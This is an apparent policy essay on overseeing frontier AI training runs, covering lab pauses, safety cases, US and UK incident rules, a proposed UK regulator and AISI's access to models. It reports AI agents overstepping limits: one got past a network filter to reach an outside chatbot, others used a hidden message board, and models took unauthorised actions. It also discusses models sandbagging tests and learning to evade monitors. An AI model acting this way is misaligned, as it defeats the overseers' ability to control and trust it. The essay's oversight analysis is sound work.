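Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI first responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI also required its strictest security for all work on Astra and on cyber models, which left many training and testing jobs paused until staff could move them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI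 restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

Eight days later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power,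 because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

The guidelines came out a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the run may not have met them. But they partly provide the earlier start that Feakins and colleagues asked for in March.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a fuller process, in which a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

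| Stage | What happens | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | Alignment and system-level controls matter more as access widens, alongside monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

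At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough given the model's abilities and access. OpenAI admits that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It also says the Hugging Face breach showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.

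In effect, OpenAI is making a containment argument like the one AISI sketched in January 2025. Two parts of it need outside scrutiny. Monitoring relies on properties of the models, and Taylor and colleagues at AISI had found that many of these properties were weakening. The argument also relies on models to search for escape routes, and if they deliberately do badly, the containment will look stronger than it is. Human attackers and models from other companies would provide a useful check.

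Staged access also limits the harm from failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed problems that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. A developer therefore can't finish the safety argument before anyone uses the model, but it can restrict early uses to those where an unexpected failure would do little damage.

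Feakins and colleagues' objection to arguing the safety of each stage separately may also apply to the separate reviews. A reward that encourages persistence might seem harmless in a sealed sandbox but become dangerous once employees connect the model to their email. The review before internal deployment should therefore re-examine the training decisions in light of the new access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's Risk Reports

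OpenAI has made at least one costly decision not to release a model. In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's November document gives this decision as an example of holding back a model to allow more time to meet safety standards.

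The reported fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in how it tended to behave rather than in how capable it was. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at its highest level of cyber capability, so an evaluation body that measured only capabilities might have found nothing new to object to in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time. To check, an outside reviewer would need both models' results on the same scope tests, the pass mark and the date OpenAI set it. The reviewer would also need to see what OpenAI decided about using GPT-6.1 internally, since a company can still do that after cancelling a release.

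Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and based it partly on Risk Reports, in which it assesses the risks. Semafor reported that the rewrite also dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

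A Risk Report can therefore contain a bad assessment without obliging Anthropic to stop. OpenAI's guidelines require documentation for a run to continue, which is the better rule, although OpenAI also decides whether its own documentation is good enough. Anthropic did still pause higher-risk reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks after three incidents of its own, and some environments were still on hold at the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* adds that Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

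### What Britain and the United States ask of developers

AISI set out its own view on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them. It does not seek to impose requirements, but wants developers to work with it on the most urgent technical controls and hopes the results will later inform formal standards. AISI's role is therefore to advise on how companies build models as well as to test what they have built.

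The American guidance is more specific. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluation. They focus on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The National Law Review groups the practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
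|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness to respond | Give agents only the access they need, and assume they will find mistakes in the set-up |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. protection of the monitors | Keep agents away from the monitoring systems and logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. shutdown | Preserve weights and logs, stop the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
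| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. government; 10. the public | Share near misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

Two of the recommendations concern training. The first is that a company should start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The second is that, after an incident during training, the company should recover without reinforcing the behaviour that caused the incident or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, punishing a model every time a monitor catches it misbehaving could teach it to avoid the monitor.

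The definition excludes attacks in which an outsider feeds an agent malicious instructions. That is sensible for finding the cause, since a hijacked agent needs a different fix from one that strays from its task unprompted. But companies should record both kinds of attack, because both harm the person whose network is attacked.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies also recommend independent external auditors. The government itself writes the guidance and receives reports, most of them voluntary. The National Law Review still expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a company that ignored them might struggle to defend that decision in court after an accident.

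Britain may make some reporting compulsory. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details are still undecided. Reports of near misses would be especially useful to AISI, which could learn from a company's failed containment before repeating the mistake in its own tests.

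### Who should judge a training run?

Under all these arrangements, the company still judges its own safety argument. OpenAI's November document says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI loses time and money if a run is halted, but if the run continues and an agent escapes, much of the damage may fall on another company, such as Hugging Face. An internal audit team, as discussed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), could check the model developers' work, but its members would have the same employer.

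Companies can reply that only their staff know what the model is learning during a training run, which tasks it is attempting and when its behaviour changes. A government reviewer who received a report a week later couldn't stop an attack that takes an hour. This is a good reason for the company's staff and automatic systems to keep the power to stop a run immediately.

It is a much weaker reason to let the company decide alone whether a run should start or resume. OpenAI had access to its agents' records before July and still missed a message board that the agents had used for months. METR and Redwood Research later published independent analyses of the breach, so outsiders can evidently reach useful conclusions when they have the evidence. Companies decide how much of a run outsiders see, and could show them more.

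The pauses and the shelved release show that companies sometimes refuse to go ahead. The public can't tell from them how often a company proceeds on a weak argument, because companies have little reason to announce those decisions. OpenAI could publish how many reviews it held, how many ended in a delay or refusal, and how often it changed its criteria after seeing the results.

An evaluation body could do much of the outside checking without approving every run. Before a run, the developer would give it the safety argument and the conditions for stopping, so that nobody could quietly relax them later. The body's staff would then try to defeat the monitors and the sandbox. AISI has some experience of this, having tested the internal monitors of frontier companies. After the run, the staff would read the logs from any incident and also a random sample of logs, because a company can't report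 a problem it missed. AISI's own accident is a reason to have somebody else check its containment in the same way, and AISI plans to have METR review the July incident.

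## Separating the tester from the decider: the Commons committee's 2026 proposal

An outside body can attack a company's sandbox and read its logs, but no British authority has the power to stop a training run that looks unsafe. On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed giving that power to a new regulator and leaving the testing to AISI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and about half of them concern evaluation.

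The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and wants to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. But it points out that this cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### Who would do what

Under the committee's plan, ministers decide how much risk society should accept and answer to Parliament for that decision. AISI supplies the technical evidence, and the regulator enforces the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

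Suppose ministers decide that no product on sale in Britain may let a criminal take over a well-defended company network in more than 5 per cent of attempts. AISI builds such a network, attacks it 60 times using the model with its safeguards on, and reports how many attacks succeed. The regulator then decides whether the model can go on sale.

The regulator still has a judgement to make, because 60 attempted attacks give only an estimate of the model's true success rate. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 5 per cent, all 60 attacks must fail, since a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would fail 60 times in a row only about 4.6 per cent of the time. If the regulator has to show that the rate is above 5 per cent, it needs at least seven successes. A model that succeeds between one and six times would therefore stay off the market if the burden of proof were on the developer,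 and go on sale if it were on the regulator.

The committee would require developers to substantiate their safety claims for any system designated as high-risk. Safety cases also place the burden of proof on developers. That burden makes the rule much stricter than the 5 per cent figure suggests, so ministers should choose the figure and the standard of proof together.

### From a threshold to a halt

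Ministers would have to define the harms before anyone could enforce a limit on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a proposed American framework bases its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability on "severe risk" without defining the term. It also noted that the United States had no settled definition of which cyber incidents companies must report, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them in critical infrastructure.

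British ministers could begin with a few dangers that AISI can already test for, such as network attacks. But thresholds based on existing tests would miss any danger that nobody can yet measure, so the committee proposes combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm. A court or regulator could apply that duty to a danger that no threshold covers, although companies would find it harder to know in advance what they had to do.

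The proposal also leaves a gap in access to models. The committee wants developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", but acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A regulator could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less influence over a company willing to leave the British market or planning to use a model only inside its American offices.

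Australia faces the same problem. Its government announced in November that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, and that a new regulator would enforce the rule. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee then suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. For example, American testers could examine a model in the United States and share the results. Developers would then not have to give the same access to every country. But each government would depend on the foreign institute's tests, and would need to see the methods and logs as well as the conclusion.

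The committee treats how safety claims are verified and what evidence is required before release as separate gaps. To fill them, it proposes that developers submit a safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system and that independent experts scrutinise it. Any material change in the system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment. A company could not, for example, rely on an old safety case after connecting its model to customers' email. The regulator would have to define "material", because developers change their products constantly and would otherwise report either every change or very few.

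Outside scrutiny also loses much of its value if the company controls what the public sees. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, tells the prime minister that Anthropic redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are reasonable, since a description of a working attack could help criminals. A regulator could settle disputes about them if it saw the full version.

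The power to stop would be most effective against online services, which a company can switch off. The regulator would have to act against an open-weight model before its publication, and even then a British ban wouldn't prevent a Chinese company from publishing the weights elsewhere. The regulator also couldn't halt a training run in Texas, although it could refuse to let the resulting product into Britain.

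A government can also weaken a compulsory test by setting a deadline for it. In the American framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, CAISI must evaluate a model before release, but it can't block the release, and the developer can go ahead if the tests aren't finished by a deadline. The rule's strength therefore depends on whether CAISI can finish on time. But without a deadline, a shortage of testers could keep a harmless model off the market for months. A sensible compromise would let the developer offer the model to a limited group of customers once the deadline passed, and to everyone only after the tests were finished.

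### One body instead of two

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, proposed turning AI safety institutes into independent national regulators. The institutes would set and enforce safety rules for companies whose models exceeded certain levels of computing power and general intelligence.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also favours a single body, but with a much wider remit. The body would oversee AI in every sector, test new systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that such a body might not understand how AI is used in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This objection is much weaker against ControlAI's version, which covers only frontier models.

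A single body that both tests and decides has practical advantages. The people who discover a danger can act on it the same day, without first explaining it to another organisation. The country also needs only one set of experts, in a field where experts are scarce. The European AI Office already combines the roles, since it can evaluate a model and the Commission can act on the result.

The main drawback is that AISI would have to defend its decisions. A company that lost a launch date would appeal, and AISI's researchers would have less time for tests because they would be preparing evidence for lawyers. They would also have a reason to avoid awkward discoveries. If AISI had approved a model in March, a researcher who found a serious flaw in June would be showing that her own organisation had made a mistake. AISI might still publish the finding, but a tester that had never approved the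 model could do so more easily.

AISI's accident in July is another reason for separation. The committee wants the regulator to be able to pause high-risk testing as well as training, and AISI carries out some of the riskiest tests in the country. A separate regulator could inspect AISI's containment and suspend its tests, whereas a combined body would have to decide whether to suspend its own.

ControlAI has since gone further, drafting a bill that Alex Sobel, the chair of the human rights committee, introduced in September (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could be used to build such AI.

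Enforcing that ban would still require testers. They couldn't safely check whether a model met the definition by letting it try to overpower the authorities, so they would have to look for earlier signs, such as an ability to evade monitoring. AISI's experience with Zero Energy, where models went from no success to complete success in a single step, suggests that those signs might come late.

### Leverage over release, and tests of products in use

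In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing models is of limited use unless someone has leverage over their release and testers also examine the products that people use. This criticism applies to both designs. The Institute's researchers reviewed the literature on evaluation and interviewed 16 experts, including four employees of companies developing generative AI. They concluded that evaluations were useful but easy to game, and often revealed little about how a model would behave outside the laboratory. One interviewee at a developer said growing pressure to release models quickly made it harder for staff to insist on serious evaluation.

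Sixteen interviews can identify a problem but can't show how common it is. In 2026, former employees described similar commercial pressures to the Commons committee, along with contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. These witnesses may have been unhappier than those who stayed, but their evidence matters because AISI relies on company staff for honest information.

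The committee's regulator would supply the influence over whether models are released. Testing products in use is harder, because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. A model that invents a detail in one answer out of 200 may be acceptable for recommending films, but a hospital using it to summarise 1,000 patient records a day would get about five false summaries. AISI could measure the error rate but would need doctors to say which errors could hurt a patient.

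The government currently leaves this work mainly to sector regulators. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's job was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach works for the hospital, where a regulator can examine the product and the people using it, but not for an agent that escapes during training, when there is no product or user.

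The two kinds of regulation can use the same tests. A health regulator and a frontier AI regulator could both ask AISI how often a model follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. If AISI were part of the frontier regulator, it would probably serve that regulator's enforcement staff first. This is a good reason to keep AISI separate, provided the law lets it share its findings.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

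Companies give AISI access to unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed, partly because doing so carries little commercial risk. If AISI could block a release, a company's lawyers might want to approve every answer its engineers gave the testers.

For access itself, this worry is weaker than it seems, because a law would replace consent. Consent has been unreliable anyway, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI even though AISI couldn't block anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but think its dependence on the companies' goodwill threatens this way of working.

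A law can't compel candour as easily. Suppose that during AISI's tests an engineer at the company notices that the model does much better with a different debugger, which AISI hasn't asked about. If she mentions it, the model's score will rise and the launch may be delayed. She has the same reason to stay quiet whether AISI makes the decision itself or sends the score to a separate regulator.

Separation therefore protects candour only if AISI can withhold some of what it learns from the regulator. But then the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. No government should accept that, so separating the two bodies can't solve the problem by itself.

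As a partial solution, the Australian committee suggested stopping regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and base penalties on what they found. Britain could apply a similar rule to incident reports and test results, while letting the regulator use the same information to delay a dangerous model.

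That would remove the threat of a fine, but a late launch may cost a company far more. The law would also need to penalise hiding a known result and protect employees who reveal one. This is why the committee's proposals on whistleblowers matter for evaluation. The engineer with the debugger might speak to AISI if her employer couldn't use her contract to punish her.

### A regulator that can't test

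A separate regulator has the opposite weakness, because without its own testers it may have to believe what companies tell it. Nuclear regulators already base their decisions on an operator's safety case, and medicines regulators base theirs on trial data from the manufacturer. These examples suggest that a regulator can work from company evidence, though in both cases the same body reviews the evidence and makes the decision.

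A medicines regulator can check a trial against established rules about control groups, side effects and record-keeping. AI developers have no equally settled rules for drawing out a model's abilities, and two competent teams can get very different scores from the same model. An AI regulator therefore needs independent tests more than a medicines regulator does. It could get them from AISI, but it would need enough technical staff of its own to choose the right tests and notice when a result didn't support a company's conclusion.

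It would also have to use the evidence available. The US government already had a federal testing body when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the order wasn't based on any systematic finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations.

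AISI had already found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its Trends Report of December 2025, six months before the order, so one more jailbreak was poor evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. The officials may still have been right to worry. A British law could require the regulator to get AISI's assessment before prohibiting a release. In an emergency, the regulator could act first and get the assessment within days.

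Separating AISI from the regulator would still leave it close to ministers. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the ministers who would set the acceptable level of risk also control its budget. They want AI investment as well as safety, so they might prefer not to publish a result that embarrassed a large investor. Parliament has had some trouble reaching AISI too. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained in September that a meeting requested almost two months earlier was still unconfirmed. That may have been only a scheduling problem, but a legal duty to publish findings and answer to Parliament would make AISI less dependent on ministers' goodwill.

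### The government's position

The government hasn't accepted or rejected the idea of a regulator. On 23 September, eight weeks before the committee reported, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He promised to keep examining whether existing institutions and rules were adequate, but didn't commit to a bill.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, made the question more urgent in a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November. They wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Although "highly uncertain", they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying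 there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

If AISI is right, the developer of a substantially more capable model couldn't show that its safety techniques were adequate. The committee's burden of proof could then force the regulator to refuse permission until the science improved. Ministers might want that result, but they should decide whether they do before passing the law. Otherwise, the regulator would come under great pressure to lower the standard when it faced its first major refusal.

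Andy Burnham quoted the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November and proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which 10 Downing Street published the same day:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
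- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Byrne told him that these echoed many of the committee's principles. They overlap most on incident reporting and independent verification, and Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. But under the guardrail that lets people "step in", it is unclear whether a company or a regulator would do so. The announcement included no AI regulator or AI bill. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The checks would therefore remain voluntary for now, apart from the incident reporting that Narayan had already proposed to put into law.

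Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami. An agreement could solve the problem of foreign developers far better than a British law. But the leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. The committee had already said that international negotiations must not delay British safeguards.

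The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepted that a frontier AI regulator might eventually be needed, but noted that safety standards and the science behind them were still immature. That is a good reason to leave detailed test methods out of the bill, but not to delay powers to obtain a model or suspend a service, which a regulator could use without settled standards if a test uncovered an obvious danger.

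As of early December 2026, the government did not appear to have published a formal reply to the committee. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, which in this case would be by about 18 January 2027.

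## How the priorities compete for staff, access and time

The regulator that the Commons committee wants would give AISI more work, because the regulator would need independent tests before a release and technical evidence whenever a company disputed a decision. AISI already tests for dangerous capabilities, researches safety cases and measures trends, and these tasks require many of the same specialists. A hacking expert who spends a week on a new model can't spend that week looking for mistakes in a developer's safety argument.

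### Budgets and staff

AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, more than any other government body that tests frontier models. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that it had roughly 100 employees, although AISI claims more than 100 technical staff alone. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would give the institute another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget.

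Its American counterpart received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts this at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, says AISI had almost six times as much as the American centre, because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which raised the centre's funds for 2026 to about $15 million.

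Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, so the centre probably employs a few dozen people at most. In October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would be hard to replace. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work needs closer to $100 million.

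The difference may already show in the results. Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is only weak evidence that AISI tests better, because the centre does some of its work in classified settings and may report its findings privately.

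Capability tests are limited more by staff than by computing power. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at it cost about $2,000, based on the median of $168 a run.

### What each job uses

Under AISI's 2024 plan, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Work by specialists could add several more weeks. AISI described these timelines as an ideal it was working towards.

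Reviewing a company's argument can take just as long. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the risk that the model would secretly undermine the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February, received a revised one on 3 March and published its findings on 12 March, 29 days after the original date. A government reviewer would need the kinds of internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees that METR had drawn on in an earlier review of a pilot report by Anthropic.

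| What the job uses | Dangerous capability evaluation | Safety case review | State-of-the-art assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Experts in hacking, biology or chemistry, and engineers skilled at elicitation | People who can judge an argument, question managers and attack safeguards | Engineers who maintain a fixed set of tests, and experts who write harder ones |
| Computing time | High: up to 100 million tokens a run on The Last Ones | Low for reading, higher if reviewers repeat the tests | Low per run (2.5 million tokens on AISI's shorter hacking tasks), but every new model needs testing |
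| Depth of access | The model without safeguards, preferably with the option to train it further | The model as customers will use it, a version without safeguards, and training records | Public models for most subjects, versions without safeguards for hacking and biology |
| Company documents | Some: the company's own results and advice on elicitation | Many: the argument, internal results, logs and staff interviews | Almost none |
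| Time before release | From a few days to several weeks | About four weeks, judging by METR's review | None, though early access makes the figures more current |

New models arrive faster than one team could examine them thoroughly. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. That is about one every three and a half weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least five between them, which would take a single team at least 20 weeks to test at four weeks per model.

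AISI saves some of this time by writing and approving the experiments, and drafting the report, before it receives the model. In 2024 it was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar version of the model. That would ease the pressure before a launch, but testers would miss any ability the model gained late in training.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Until September, AISI's access to American models had been unusually good. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. Four days later a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had access to both models before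 their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. The model's safeguards are relaxed, and only approved partners can use it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

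On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*), and OpenAI declined to comment.

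It is less clear why AISI missed Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* linked this to the same White House request, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with other countries, and an official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, so the policy may have delayed AISI's access rather than prevented it. But if American officials took the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows and the developer launched the next day, AISI would not have time for even its quickest tests before the launch.

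The British government has said little about what access AISI regained. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. This doesn't show that AISI had received Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, because Google makes Gemini and the reported request was to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those three models had been out for 20 days by then, too late for pre-release testing. AISI did have deep access to at least one later OpenAI model, because it ran GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards for the Zero Energy results it published in December.

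Narayan was confident about future access but told reporters that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had warned more bluntly, in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology.

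Tracking the newest systems would suffer least if AISI lost early access for a long time. AISI could still download open-weight models, measure how far they trailed the closed ones and test products already on sale. Its charts would be a few weeks late and would omit models that companies don't release. Hacking and biology would be harder to test because the public version of a model may refuse the tasks, so AISI would still need the developer's help, though not necessarily before release.

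Capability tests could continue on released models but would be less useful. A developer couldn't fix a weakness before launch, and the NCSC would have less time to warn network managers before criminals tried to get past the safeguards.

Safety case reviews would suffer most if a company restricted access. If it sent its documents but withheld the model, reviewers couldn't check the technical claims. Once the product was on sale, they could try to break its public safeguards, but they would still need the company's consent or a legal power to see its training records and internal test results.

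### Evaluators inside the companies

While AISI's access was in doubt, some developers offered private evaluators more access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard.

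Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to its own risk assessors', according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

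Other evaluators get less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more reluctant to talk to evaluators, who need to hear about problems that don't appear in the documents.

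Embedded evaluators have the documents and the contact with staff that a safety case review needs and that a government body often lacks. But six people can read only part of what a frontier company produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six would spend most of their capacity keeping up. METR also analysed the Hugging Face breach, has been investigating Anthropic's incidents and is due to review AISI's. Hiring more evaluators for companies could make it harder for governments to recruit, because both need the same small group of people.

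Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn told Associated Press that the role of government testers becomes less clear if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testers can run classified tests using a state's knowledge of attack methods, which METR doesn't gain by working inside Anthropic. A company can also remove an embedded evaluator whenever it wants. AISI's access is voluntary today too, but Parliament could make it a condition of selling a model in Britain.

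### What a clean result is worth

How an evaluation body should divide its specialists depends partly on how much they learn from a test that finds nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test detects a dangerous capability in 70 per cent of the systems that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that don't.

If *p* is the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, then the probability after a negative result is

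0.30*p* / (0.30*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*))

For a fairly weak model, *p* might be 20 per cent. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the capability, and the test misses six of them. The other 80 don't have it, and the test correctly clears 76. That makes 82 negative results, of which six are wrong, so a negative result lowers the probability from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

For a much stronger model, *p* might be 80 per cent. Of 100 such models, the same test misses 24 of the 80 that have the dangerous capability and clears 19 of the 20 that don't. That makes 24 of the 43 negative results wrong, so a model that passes still has about a 56 per cent chance of having the capability, down from 80 per cent but still more likely than not.

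For one negative result to cut the chance that the stronger model has the capability from 80 per cent to 7 per cent, the test would need to detect the capability about 98 per cent of the time. The testers could also repeat the original test. Three independent negative results would cut the chance to about 11 per cent, but repeated tests are rarely independent. If the first team failed because it didn't know the right prompt, a second team using the same method will probably fail too, and a model that deliberately underperforms can do so every time.

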